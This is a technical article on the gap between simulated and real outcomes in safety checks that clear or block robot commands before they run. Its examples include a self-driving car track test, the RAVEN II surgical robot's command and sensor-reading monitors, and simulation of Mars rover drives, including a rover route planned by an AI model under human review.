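# The sim-to-real gap in safety checks on commands that have not yet been executed

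## How a command is checked before it runs, and where the check can go wrong

Some autonomous machines test a command before they carry it out. One program predicts what would happen if, for example, a robot's arm swung left or a vehicle pulled into a junction. Another program compares the prediction with a safety rule, and the machine moves only if the command passes. Engineers have built such checks for surgical robots, Mars rovers, drones, humanoid robots and self-driving cars, because a crash in a simulator does no damage.

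A *command check* is any procedure that clears or blocks a proposed command before the machine executes it. A *simulator* is the program that predicts the command's outcome, and engineers either write it from the laws of physics or train it on data. Its predictions never match the world exactly. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what happens, or what the sensors read. Much of the research on the gap concerns training, where a robot learns a skill in simulation and then performs worse on real hardware. A command check requires less accuracy from its simulator, because many details of the prediction can be wrong as long as the command is correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

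The check's result can be wrong in two ways. A *false clearance* lets through a command that is unsafe in reality, and a *false block* stops a command that would have been safe.

### From command to verdict

In its full form the check is a chain of seven links:

1. A planner, a human operator or a neural network proposes a command, for instance "drive forward at 1.2 metres per second".
2. Software estimates the present state: where the machine is, how fast it is moving, what stands around it.
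3. The simulator computes, in small steps of time, how the machine and its surroundings would move under the command.
4. A *sensor model* turns each predicted state into the readings that the machine's sensors would return, such as camera images or lidar points (distances that a laser scanner measures).
5. Perception software, ideally the same software that runs on the machine, turns those readings into objects and distances.
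6. A safety rule compares the result with a limit.
7. The check returns its verdict, clear or block.

The standard notation for links 3 and 4 comes from control theory. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write a transition model T, which gives the next state from the present state s and the action a, and an observation model O, which gives the sensor reading from the state. The simulator has one such pair and the real world has another, so the gap has two main parts:

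$$G_{dyn} = E_{(s,a)}\left[D\left(T_{sim}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{real}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{perc} = E_{s}\left[D\left(O_{sim}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{real}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

Here D is some measure of how far apart two predictions are, and E averages it over states and actions that occur in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a controller's average scores in simulation and in the world. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because a robust controller tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. A safety check's verdict is even coarser than a score, since it changes only when errors push the predicted quantity across the safety rule's limit.

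Many checks leave out steps. For example, a rule that reads the simulator's internal state directly needs neither a sensor model nor perception software. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that a physics engine gives an object's exact position, while perception on a real robot only estimates it. Reading the state directly therefore removes one source of error from the simulation, but it also assumes perfect perception.

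Systems also differ in where they check commands. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places one check after the planner and another just before the hardware. If the first check rejects a plan, the plan goes back for replanning. At the second, a *safety filter* can replace a dangerous motor command with a safe one.

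### Where errors enter

An experiment with a real car shows most of the possible errors. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Apollo. In their scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, pausing partway. They first ran the scenario in a *digital twin*, a simulator matched to the test track, and then ran selected cases on the track itself in Concord, California. Their safety rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

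The check can first go wrong in the state estimate. A GPS error, for example, can make the simulated car start somewhere other than where the real car is. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a similar failure in a warehouse, where an out-of-date map makes an aisle look emptier than it is and every later step follows correctly from that false premise.

The simulator can also get the dynamics wrong. The simulated Lincoln turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of error: real links bend and real joints have play, friction changes with speed, a battery under load delivers less voltage and so less torque, parts wear, and small integration errors add up over a long run. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates kinematic errors, such as wrong joint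 limits or poor calibration, which careful modelling can often reduce, from dynamic errors, such as those from friction, contact and motor lag, which are harder to remove.

A simulator cannot detect a collision with an object missing from its simulated world, such as a pallet hidden behind a shelf. It also represents a person only partly if it moves them along a fixed path, because real people react in ways that no script covers.

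Simulated sensor readings can be wrong even when the rest of the simulated world is accurate. Fremont and colleagues list sparser lidar points in simulation and synthetic camera images among the likely causes of disagreement between simulation and track tests. They warn that even small rendering details could change the output of Apollo's perception software. Perception also failed in the one track run that ended in a collision, where Apollo had not detected the dummy for at least a second.

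Timing is easy to overlook because it is not visible in images. *Physical AI* (2026) approximates the total delay of a robot that processes its data in sequence as the sum of the delays from perception, state estimation, the choice of action, communication and the motors. When these parts run on separate clocks, the delay also varies from moment to moment, so a simulator with one fixed delay models a slightly different robot. In the track experiment, Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

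The last kind of error can occur even when the simulation is correct, because the rule applied to it can be flawed. The Lincoln's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, and its side is 0.95 m from the centre. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre is therefore about 0.3 m from the bumper when standing in front of the car, but nearly 1.5 m from the door when standing beside it (ignoring the pedestrian's own width). The 2.5 m rule treats the two positions alike. The same fault would occur with a perfect simulator or real sensor data, so comparing simulated and real verdicts cannot reveal it.

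The sources of error are hard to separate after a run. Fremont and colleagues took recordings from four track runs, extracted the pedestrian dummy's actual timing, and simulated each run five times with those values, which removed the mismatch in the pedestrian's timing but no other errors. They compared paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two timed paths in metres or seconds. The real runs still differed from their simulations by 5 to 11 units. The five simulations of each run should have been identical, but they differed from one another by 1 to 4 units. The simulator itself was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A good part of the apparent sim-to-real gap may therefore be variation between repeated runs of the same system.

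### A delay that flips the verdict

The effect of one such error on a verdict is easiest to follow in a check simple enough to work by hand. Or gives a formula for the clear distance that a moving robot needs in order to stop:

$$d_{stop} = v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

The speed is v, the delay between an event and the start of braking is τ, the braking rate is a, and m is a *safety margin*, extra distance that the command must have before the check clears it. (Or heads a company in this field, STATE16, and his paper is a review. Its definitions are useful; it is not independent evidence that any product works.)

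Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 m/s, can brake at 1.6 m/s², and needs a margin of 0.2 m. The simulator assumes a delay of 0.10 s, so the robot covers 0.12 m before it brakes and 0.45 m while braking. With the margin, it needs 0.77 m. An obstacle stands 0.85 m ahead, so the check clears the command. On the real robot, the delay is 0.25 s, so it covers 0.30 m before it brakes and needs 0.95 m in total. With the real delay, the check would have blocked the command.

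The real robot does not hit the obstacle. It travels 0.75 m and stops 0.10 m short, which is half the required margin, so the check has passed a command that its own rule forbids. A collision would require a delay of more than a third of a second. The episode would still count as what Or calls a *silent failure*, in which a system authorises an action that is invalid in the true state of the world, or authorises it on insufficient evidence, and keeps running as though nothing were wrong. The definition includes commands that turn out to be harmless by luck.

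The example also shows that errors from different links use up the same safety margin. In simulation the command passed with 0.08 m to spare. A delay 0.07 s longer than assumed would use up that margin, as would a braking rate about 15 per cent lower than assumed, perhaps because of a dusty floor, or a distance sensor that places the obstacle 8 cm too far away. Each error might look negligible to the engineer responsible for that component. Their relative importance also changes with speed, because the stopping distance added by a delay error grows in proportion to speed, while the distance added by a braking error grows with the square of speed. Which mismatch matters most therefore depends on what the machine is doing and which limit it is near.

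### Realistic data and reliable verdicts

The stopping formula leaves out the warehouse's shelves, light and floor, but it still gives the correct result if it uses the right delay. A simulator can produce convincing video and still be wrong about which commands are safe.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether two driving world models, Vista and Epona, generate video that matches the commanded manoeuvre. World models are neural networks that predict future observations from past ones and a proposed action. For each of 400 clips from real drives, the team commanded one of eight manoeuvres, had each model generate the video that should follow, and used a separate pretrained network to identify the manoeuvre shown. Vista scored better on visual quality, with 151.3 against Epona's 159.4 on the most common measure, where lower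 is better, and a wider lead on a variant more sensitive to motion. But its videos showed the commanded manoeuvre in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for Epona's and 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Vista's videos also strayed further from the commanded path, by 4.56 m on average against 2.35 m for Epona's.

A check built on Vista would often have judged a different manoeuvre from the one proposed. Results from two models show that a model can generate high-quality video without following the command, but not how often this happens, and the authors present the test as an illustration. Epona did better, but its result shows only that the video tends to follow the command, not whether a real car would have moved that way.

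Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, trace the problem to the difference between predicting what usually comes next in a situation and predicting what would come next if somebody set the action from outside, whatever the situation. If cars in driving logs nearly always brake when a pedestrian steps out, a model can learn that pattern perfectly and produce lifelike footage of cars braking, yet still have no sound prediction for a car that keeps going. A command check needs that prediction. Yu and colleagues argue that a model meant for decisions should be judged by the decisions it supports. They also draw on older planning research to point out that a model that is accurate only where errors would change the decision can be more useful than one with a lower average error.

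### Counting wrong verdicts

The natural way to judge a check by its decisions is a *paired run*, in which the same command goes through both the simulator and the real machine. *Verdict agreement* is the share of commands for which the check gives the same verdict on simulated and real sensor data. This measure is reasonable but can easily mislead. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 commands are checked, 50 of them are unsafe, and the safety rule always gives the right answer on real data.

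| | Unsafe in reality | Safe in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared in simulation | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Blocked in simulation | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Simulated and real verdicts agree on 976 of 1,000 commands, or 97.6 per cent, but the check cleared 5 of the 50 unsafe commands. A check that cleared every command would still reach 95 per cent agreement, because when most commands are safe, the agreement rate mostly reflects the proportion of safe commands.

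Or measures the two errors separately. The unsafe-action intervention rate is the share of unsafe commands that the check stops or changes, here 45 of 50. The false block rate is the share of safe commands that it stops or changes, here 19 of 950, or 2 per cent. He adds a third rate that counts only interventions that arrive before the hardware is committed, since a correct block cannot protect anyone if it arrives after the arm has moved. Wan and colleagues also want the errors reported separately, each with the number of cases it is based on. They use "false positive" for a bad behaviour that the judge accepts, which corresponds to a false clearance, whereas in work on alarms the term means a needless alarm.

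In their track experiment, Fremont and colleagues ran seven test cases a total of 23 times. Of the 8 runs that the simulator had flagged as unsafe, 5 broke the rule on the track, including one that involved a collision. Of the 15 runs it had cleared, 14 stayed safe. The simulator's verdict therefore matched the track result in 19 of 23 runs, about 83 per cent, but it had cleared one of the six runs that proved unsafe. With numbers this small, the true share of unsafe runs that the simulator would clear could be anything from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. That standard 95 per cent interval is, if anything, too narrow, because it treats repeats of the same test as independent. The software dates from 2019, so these rates don't describe any current car.

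In the single false clearance, the car kept 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track, where Apollo's planner alternated between yielding and overtaking. In two other runs of the same test, the car stayed well clear. A safety margin would have had to exceed 3.35 m to block this test in simulation, and it would also have blocked three other tests, whose ten track runs were all safe. Margins work when errors are small and steady, but here the outcome depended on whether the planner happened to yield or overtake.

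### The commands that nobody ran

Most operators have no track or dummy and must rely on logs. If a machine never runs blocked commands, its logs contain no real outcomes for them, even when the block was false. Such logs would omit the entire row of blocked commands in the table above, leaving only the 936 cleared commands, of which 5 went wrong.

The quality of a check can't be worked out from only the commands that ran. A second check might also block 64 commands out of 1,000, but in a setting where only 5 are unsafe. If it cleared all 5 and blocked only safe commands, its logs would match the first check's, with 936 commands run and 5 of them bad, even though the first check stops nine in ten unsafe commands and the second stops none. Verdict agreement, the false block rate and the share of unsafe commands stopped all depend on the missing row, which is what the blocked commands would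 have done.

Data from ordinary operation has a similar bias even where no check was in force. Driving logs contain only the actions that human drivers chose, so a simulator trained on them has data only for such actions, and a proposed command may be very different. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Kim and colleagues note that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures. As a result, the simulator is least tested on the commands that the check is meant to catch.

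One remedy is to run "unsafe" commands on purpose where nobody can be hurt, as Fremont and colleagues did with their dummy. This is slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for some 25 runs. It also creates a sampling problem. In simulation only 2 per cent of 1,294 generated test cases broke the safety rule, but more than a third of the track runs came from that group. If one in fifteen of the remaining cases, which the simulation cleared, were really unsafe, the cleared cases would contain about five times as many unsafe ones as the blocked cases. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because the team picked several of the cleared tests for being close to failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists the effect of simulator fidelity on safety claims among the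 field's open questions, and describes its own worked example of relating simulated to real test outcomes as a first step.

### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Because real outcomes are so hard to obtain, a check may use a substitute, such as a learned judge or the machine's own confidence. Wan and colleagues compare such substitutes on availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early it arrives and how often one can be obtained. Credibility is how much a good score reveals about what the robot actually did. Human judges are credible, but their verdicts take a lot of effort to collect. Trained neural networks take little computation to query, and their reliability depends on how closely the case resembles their training data. Signals from inside the robot's own model take almost no extra computation, but they describe the model, so a failure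 that the model does not represent as a failure gets a good score. Across these three kinds of substitute, credibility falls as availability rises.

Wan and colleagues inferred this trade-off from the literature and did not run all 150 methods on a common task. Written rules fit it least well, since they take little compute, give repeatable results and sometimes come with proofs. According to the survey, though, such a rule holds only where the state estimate and the assumed dynamics hold, so it still depends on links 2 and 3 of the chain.

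A command check is at the demanding end of this scale because it must finish before the machine moves, sometimes within milliseconds, and a wrong result can damage hardware. Its inputs are also not a random sample, since a planner that tries many commands until one passes is in effect searching for places where the simulator is too optimistic. Yu and colleagues describe this as an established failure of planning with learned models. A simulator can therefore be right on average but wrong about the commands that reach the hardware. The same search undermines statistical safeguards such as conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from past errors and is reliable only if new cases resemble the old ones. Wan and colleagues report that every agreement rate they collected came from candidates that nobody had selected to exploit the judge's errors, and that robotics still lacks a shared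 benchmark for measuring how easily such a search succeeds.

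## A surgical robot that predicts the effect of each motor command

RAVEN II is an open research platform for robotic surgery. A surgeon at a console moves two hand controls, and software converts the movements into torques for the motors of two slender arms. In each arm, three joints (a shoulder, an elbow and a slide that pushes the instrument in and out) largely determine the tool's position, and four smaller ones determine its orientation. The motors sit at the base and pull on the joints through cables, which keeps the arms light. The software sends new motor commands every millisecond, so any check has to finish within that time.

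The robot's built-in check compares the electrical current that each command requests with a fixed limit. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes two weaknesses in this check. The limit doesn't account for what the current will do to the arm. The software also runs the check before it sends the command to an interface board, so if the command changes in between, the motors execute an unchecked command. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The paper focuses on intruders who alter commands, but a software fault that alters them has the same effect on the arm.

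The team's own check intercepts each command after the control software has finished with it and predicts the resulting movement. The best place for the check would be the interface board, the last computer before the motors. The board's 8-bit microcontroller may be too weak to run the prediction, so the team suggested adding a separate trusted chip.

### One step of the model

The check contains a small simulator. Its state x consists of the positions and velocities of the three positioning joints and their motors. Alemzadeh and colleagues left out the other four joints to save computing time. Two sets of second-order differential equations, one for the motors and one for the arm's links, give the accelerations that follow from a motor command u. The simulator then takes a single step of length h = 1 ms:

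$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,f(x_k, u_k)$$

Here f contains the velocities and accelerations. The team took masses and inertias from the robot's design files and adjusted the remaining coefficients by hand until the simulated arm moved much like the real one.

A step takes 0.011 ms on average, about 1 per cent of the time available. A more elaborate integration method took 0.032 ms and was no more accurate overall, which suggests that most of the error came from the equations and their coefficients. In ten runs in which the model and the robot received the same commands, the model's average error was 1.0° at the shoulder, 1.4° at the elbow and 1.3 mm at the slide. These errors are averaged over whole trajectories, so they are a poor guide to the error of a single step.

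On the advice of surgeons, the team defined a command as unsafe if it would make the tool jump more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 ms. To detect such jumps, the check compares predicted motor velocity, motor acceleration and joint velocity with limits. The team set these limits between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles of the values from 600 fault-free runs of the model along two trajectories. The check raises an alarm only if all three quantities exceed their limits. The robot can then hold its last safe state or make an emergency stop.

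The published detection rates come from simulated runs in which the team corrupted either the surgeon's input or the motor torques:

| | Harmful runs detected | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input (1,925 runs), model-based check | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Corrupted input, built-in checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Corrupted torque (1,361 runs), model-based check | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Corrupted torque, built-in checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

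The prediction caught many jumps that the built-in checks missed, but it also raised more false alarms. Alemzadeh and colleagues report accuracies of 88 per cent for runs with corrupted input and 92 per cent for runs with corrupted torque. These figures imply that about a fifth of the input runs and a third of the torque runs were harmful, and that roughly 36 per cent of the new check's alarms were false for corrupted input and 20 per cent for corrupted torque. Harmful commands would be far rarer in an operation, so nearly every alarm would block a safe command. The team counts an unwanted halt during surgery as a harm.

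The team repeated representative cases on the physical robot to confirm that it behaved consistently with the model. But the rates in the table are for a simulated RAVEN II in 2016, and the thresholds also came from the model. Neither the rates nor the thresholds show how much worse the check would do on real hardware.

### How small a jump the check can detect

Predicting only one step ahead gives errors little time to grow. If the predicted acceleration is wrong by δa, the predicted position is wrong by ½δa·t² after time t. An acceleration error of 2 m/s² therefore shifts the tool's predicted position by 0.001 mm after 1 ms, but by 10 mm after 100 ms. Each new prediction also starts from the latest reported state, so earlier prediction errors do not carry over.

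The remaining error still limits what the check can detect. Suppose that the predicted jump differs from the real one by a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and ignore the tool's ordinary motion. At 1,000 commands per second, the check judges 3.6 million commands per hour. To keep false alarms to one per hour, the threshold must be about 5.0σ. To be detected nine times out of ten, a harmful jump must exceed the threshold by another 1.3σ:

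$$x_{min} \approx (5.0 + 1.3)\,\sigma = 6.3\,\sigma$$

Detecting a 1 mm jump requires a one-step error σ of no more than 0.16 mm. If σ were 0.5 mm, the smallest reliably detectable jump would be about 3.1 mm. Lowering the threshold to 1 mm would not help, because 2.3 per cent of harmless commands would trigger an alarm, about 23 every second.

The same arithmetic explains why Alemzadeh and colleagues required three signals to agree. If one or two ordinary commands in a thousand exceed the limit on a single signal, that signal alone would produce one or two false alarms per second. Requiring agreement removes many of these, but fewer than if the signals were independent, because a joint moves fast when its motor does. The percentiles also lack the kind of guarantee that statistically calibrated margins have, and a third trajectory might exceed them more often.

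Setting a threshold is harder for real model errors than for errors that follow a bell curve. In a thesis on cable-driven mechanisms that used RAVEN II for its experiments, Miyasaka modelled two causes of real errors. A cable's stretch depends on how it was loaded before, and friction at the pulleys changes with cable tension. Such errors persist from one millisecond to the next and may be worst in particular movements. A threshold that works on average could then produce a burst of false alarms whenever the surgeon makes one of those movements.

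### Beyond the next millisecond

Much of a command's effect appears only after the period the prediction covers. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, fitted a model to recordings from the robot and found that its joints take 9 to 26 ms to complete 90 per cent of a commanded change of position. Limits on velocity and acceleration partly compensate, since both rise before the arm has travelled far. But these limits can also mislead. In the 2016 simulations, brief errors in motor torque made the velocity jump but left the arm's position unchanged, because the robot's controller corrected them in the following cycles. A check that predicts only one step ahead cannot account for those corrections.

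Slow movements present the opposite problem. A tool advancing at 10 mm/s moves only 0.01 mm per step, far below any limit on jumps, even if it is about to enter an artery. The model includes motors and joints but no tissue, and the robot cannot easily measure contact. Chiang notes in *Sensorless Contact Force Estimation on Raven II Surgical Robot Platform* that the need for sterilisation makes it harder to mount force sensors on the tool, and that the nonlinear behaviour of the cables adds to the difficulty.

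Some errors can be recognised only by knowing what the surgeon is trying to do. For example, opening the gripper is an error while the surgeon is carrying a needle across, but not when the surgeon wants to release it. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, therefore trained one neural network to recognise the current gesture and others to detect errors typical of that gesture. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors detected and has a maximum of 1. For faults during a block-moving task on a simulated RAVEN II, the system scored 0.88 with an average reaction window of 1,693 ms. For human errors in suturing on another research robot, it scored 0.76 with a window of only 57 ms. Recognising gestures lets a monitor detect more kinds of error,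 but these networks learn from examples of mistakes and do not compute what a command will do.

### A wrong starting position

Every prediction also depends on its starting state. RAVEN II has no position sensors on its joints, so it infers their positions from the motors. Because the cables between the motors and joints stretch, the robot's reported tool position can be wrong by up to 10 mm, according to *Real-time Data Driven Precision Estimator for RAVEN-II Surgical Robot End Effector Position* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The paper gives 1 mm as the largest error that semi-autonomous abdominal surgery can tolerate.

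Peng, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots*, attached temporary sensors to the joints. The reported positions were off by about 2° at the shoulder, 8° at the elbow and 11.7 mm at the slide, which together put the tool about 20 mm from its reported position. Most of this error was a constant offset, and subtracting it left errors of roughly 0.9°, 1.1° and 0.5 mm. A constant offset has little effect on a check for jumps, because it largely cancels out when the check subtracts the present position from the predicted one. But it would make a check useless for keeping the tool 5 mm away from a blood vessel.

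A neural network that corrected the readings reduced the shoulder error to about 0.11°, but the remaining error grew with use, reaching 0.86° after six hours of moving a 500 g load. Wrong calibration data can also make a controller introduce errors. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) describes an experiment in which altered calibration values made an industrial robot's motor move erratically, because the controller was correcting for a measurement error different from the real one.

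### False readings on the return path

A check on outgoing commands uses the robot's reported position without verifying it. Suppose a fault or tampering makes the reading drift by 0.002 mm every millisecond, and the controller moves the arm to compensate. Each command produces a tiny movement and passes the check, yet after one second the tool is 2 mm out of place. A surgeon watching the camera image may notice the error, but a robot operating autonomously on the same readings lacks that safeguard.

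Zhang and colleagues make this objection to the 2016 check. In September 2026 they published a study of how well a monitor can detect false readings in the data the robot sends back. A neural network received eight reported joint positions, eight motor torques and the latest changes at the three positioning joints, in windows of 227 ms. The data came from the 2024 calibration project, which recorded the robot's own readings alongside those of the external sensors. The recordings covered only normal operation, so the team added false readings to them by computer.

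To measure sensitivity without choosing an alarm threshold, the team compared the network's scores for random pairs of altered and clean windows. A deviation counted as detectable if the altered window scored higher in 90 per cent of pairs. At the tool, the smallest detectable deviation was 0.142 mm for a sudden step, 0.031 mm for random noise and 1.300 mm for a gradual ramp. In the outgoing commands, steps were detectable from 0.29 mm, but ramps and noise went undetected at every size tested. A slow change in the commands can resemble a surgeon shifting posture, and added noise can resemble hand tremor.

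These figures do not apply in an operating theatre. The paper's abstract describes them as deviations that the monitor can resolve at an acceptable alarm rate, but its results give no detectable size for any of the three patterns once the number of alarms is limited. A rough calculation, which assumes that clean and altered scores follow bell curves of equal width, shows how this can happen. The monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour, so one false alarm per hour requires a threshold 3.8 standard deviations above the average clean score. Ranking 90 per cent of pairs correctly requires the average clean and altered scores to be only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and at that separation an altered window would trigger an alarm about 2 per cent of the time. A few clean windows with unusually high scores would push the threshold higher.

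The sensitivity of simpler comparisons depends on the type of false data. By the same 90 per cent criterion, comparing desired with reported positions detects altered motor torques once they amount to 0.53 mm at the tool, but altered target positions only from 2.85 mm, because the arm follows the false target. Comparing motor torque with reported motion detects false position readings from 0.81 mm. The results for altered commands depend on the team's model of how the arm would have responded, because the robot never executed those commands.

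The network cannot detect slow drift. Over six hours under load, ordinary cable wear made the reported shoulder position drift by 0.8°, or roughly 6 mm at the tool by the study's conversion. The drift within one window is only 0.000008°, far below the 0.11° of normal variation that the torque comparison leaves unexplained. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an hourly test that compares the shoulder's error with the positions of two other motors that appear to share a cable path. The test can detect deviations as small as 0.65 mm, but it needs an external sensor on the joint. The team validated it only on the shoulder, with six data points per session, and acknowledges that an informed attacker could defeat it.

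The monitor also reports a false reading only after it arrives, so it cannot replace a check on the next command. The network predicts the tool's movement over the next 20 frames (about 150 ms), but the team has not tested using those predictions to raise alarms. The team estimates that the predictions could give a warning 3 to 10 frames early for gradual changes, but no warning for a sudden step.

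## Mars drives and flights simulated on Earth before the commands are sent

The check on RAVEN II predicts one millisecond of motion, whereas a Mars rover's drive can last several hours. Nobody on Earth can step in during the drive, because a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way, depending on the planets' positions (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore simulate a day's commands before sending them, and learn afterwards what the rover did.

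On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m along routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. It also had terrain slope data, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values a spacecraft reports about itself.

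JPL says this check ensured the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Anthropic's claim is much stronger, because the flight software can accept a command that drives the rover into soft sand.

People also reviewed the plan and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Camera images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover's drivers divided that stretch of the route more finely. (JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery as human planners therefore needs some qualification.) A simulation based on the same orbital data as the plan would have lacked the same detail.

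In its map of the second drive, NASA describes the driven track as very closely matching the planned one, which had seven waypoints. The match is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because Perseverance uses its own cameras to steer towards its waypoints and corrects its course on the way. A simulator that badly underestimated wheel slip could still have predicted nearly the same track.

### Running the flight software on Earth

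*Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes Surface Simulation (SSim), the simulator that JPL's planners use every day. Neither JPL nor Anthropic names the program used for the December check, but Anthropic's description of a simulation in daily use fits SSim.

SSim runs the rover's actual flight software on a workstation. It takes the proposed commands, the rover's current settings and stored state, the starting position of its joints, elevation maps of the terrain, and relevant files from the rover. It returns the messages the flight software would produce and a record of how the rover would move. If this was the program used in December, both descriptions of the check could be right, because the messages show whether the software accepts the commands and the record shows where the rover would go.

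The rover's stored state reaches Earth as a few hundred kilobytes of compressed data, which unpack into several hundred thousand variables, close to the 500,000 in the December announcements. If both counts refer to the same data, the figure indicates how completely the engineers copied the state of the rover's software, not how many hazards they looked for.

A simulation takes about 20 seconds on average, and the team runs about 60 per planning day, revising the commands between runs. The rejected drafts never run on Mars, so the mission's records can't show how often safe commands were rejected.

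Using the real flight software removes one large source of error, and automated tests with SSim have exposed tens of fatal bugs before they could affect the rover. But JPL designed SSim to give the same result each time it runs the same commands, and some faults depend on chance timing. On sol 390 (sols are Martian days, counted from the landing), an internal message arrived at a moment the rover's software had no planned response for, and the software shut down and restarted mid-drive. A simulation that always processes events in the same order can easily miss such a fault.

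Verma and colleagues list no camera images among SSim's inputs or outputs. In terms of the seven-link chain, SSim appears to have no sensor model for the cameras. It predicts motion over a mapped surface, so a drive that fails because the rover's vision fails would look normal in the simulation.

### What an elevation map leaves out

An elevation map gives the shape of the ground but not its strength. On loose sand the wheels can turn without moving the rover very far, and engineers call the shortfall *slip*. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), which presents a dataset of Perseverance's drives, defines it as

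$$S = \frac{\|p_{wo} - p_{vo}\|}{d_{wo}}$$

Here p_wo is the position calculated from wheel rotation, p_vo is the position calculated from successive camera images (*visual odometry*), and d_wo is the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn far enough to travel 1 m and the images show that the rover moved 0.4 m in the same direction, slip is 60 per cent.

People have traditionally predicted slip by hand. According to *SlipNet* (2024), the rover's operators identify the terrain type by eye and then read the expected slip from a curve for that terrain, which engineers derived from tests on Earth. Slip can rise steeply with slope. SpaceNews reported the values that drivers used for Opportunity in the sandy crater where it landed. Driving down a 15-degree slope, the rover would slide an extra 25 cm for every metre it tried to drive, and at 20 degrees it would slide an extra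 55 cm. Driving up a 20-degree slope, it would lose 90 cm of every metre. An error of five degrees in the slope, or a wrong guess about the type of sand, could change the prediction from slow progress to almost none.

Engineers later compared predicted and actual positions to improve the forecasts for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. A method described in Tech Briefs adjusts two numbers in a slip model until the predicted position is as close as possible to the one the rover reached, then uses the adjusted model for the next drives. The correction holds only if those drives cross similar ground.

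Spirit's last journey ended in soft soil, where such a forecast would have been hard to make. The rover became embedded in 2009, and Buntz recounts that NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. *Adams-Based Rover Terramechanics and Mobility Simulator* (2013) describes the program for planning Spirit's drives as purely kinematic, meaning it calculated movement from geometry and ignored the forces between wheel and soil. Such a program would predict the same drive over soft sand as over bedrock of the same shape. Engineers could test soils in a sandbox on Earth, but the tests took too long for daily planning.

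Artemis, the simulator that the 2013 article introduces, does include those forces. It calculates how a wheel sinks into soil and how much resistance the compacted soil creates. *Simulations of Mars Rover Traverses* (2014) reports tests of its capabilities and limits with single wheels in a laboratory and with rovers outdoors. But Artemis needs the soil's properties as an input. For ground that no rover has driven on, engineers have to infer those properties from how the surface looks, and there can be soft material underneath.

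Even an earlier crossing of the same ground does not reliably predict how much a rover will slip. On sol 548, Perseverance set out on a 200 m drive and came to a sandy ripple that it had crossed four months earlier without much slip. This time it measured 65.5 per cent slip, above the planners' limit of 60 per cent, and stopped after 20 m. The prediction was wrong even though the planners had data from a real drive by the same rover over the same spot, which was better evidence about the ripple than any simulation could have given them.

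### Limits that the rover checks as it drives

The rover stopped on sol 548 because of a second check, which it runs itself after engineers have cleared the commands. Verma and colleagues explain that the rover tests for dozens of faults eight times a second while moving, and for several others about once per metre. At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, it travels about half a centimetre between the more frequent tests. Planners set the limits on tilt, suspension angle and heading for each drive, partly from the simulation. If the terrain tilts the rover beyond its limit, it stops and waits for instructions, so it need not keep driving for hours when the simulation is wrong.

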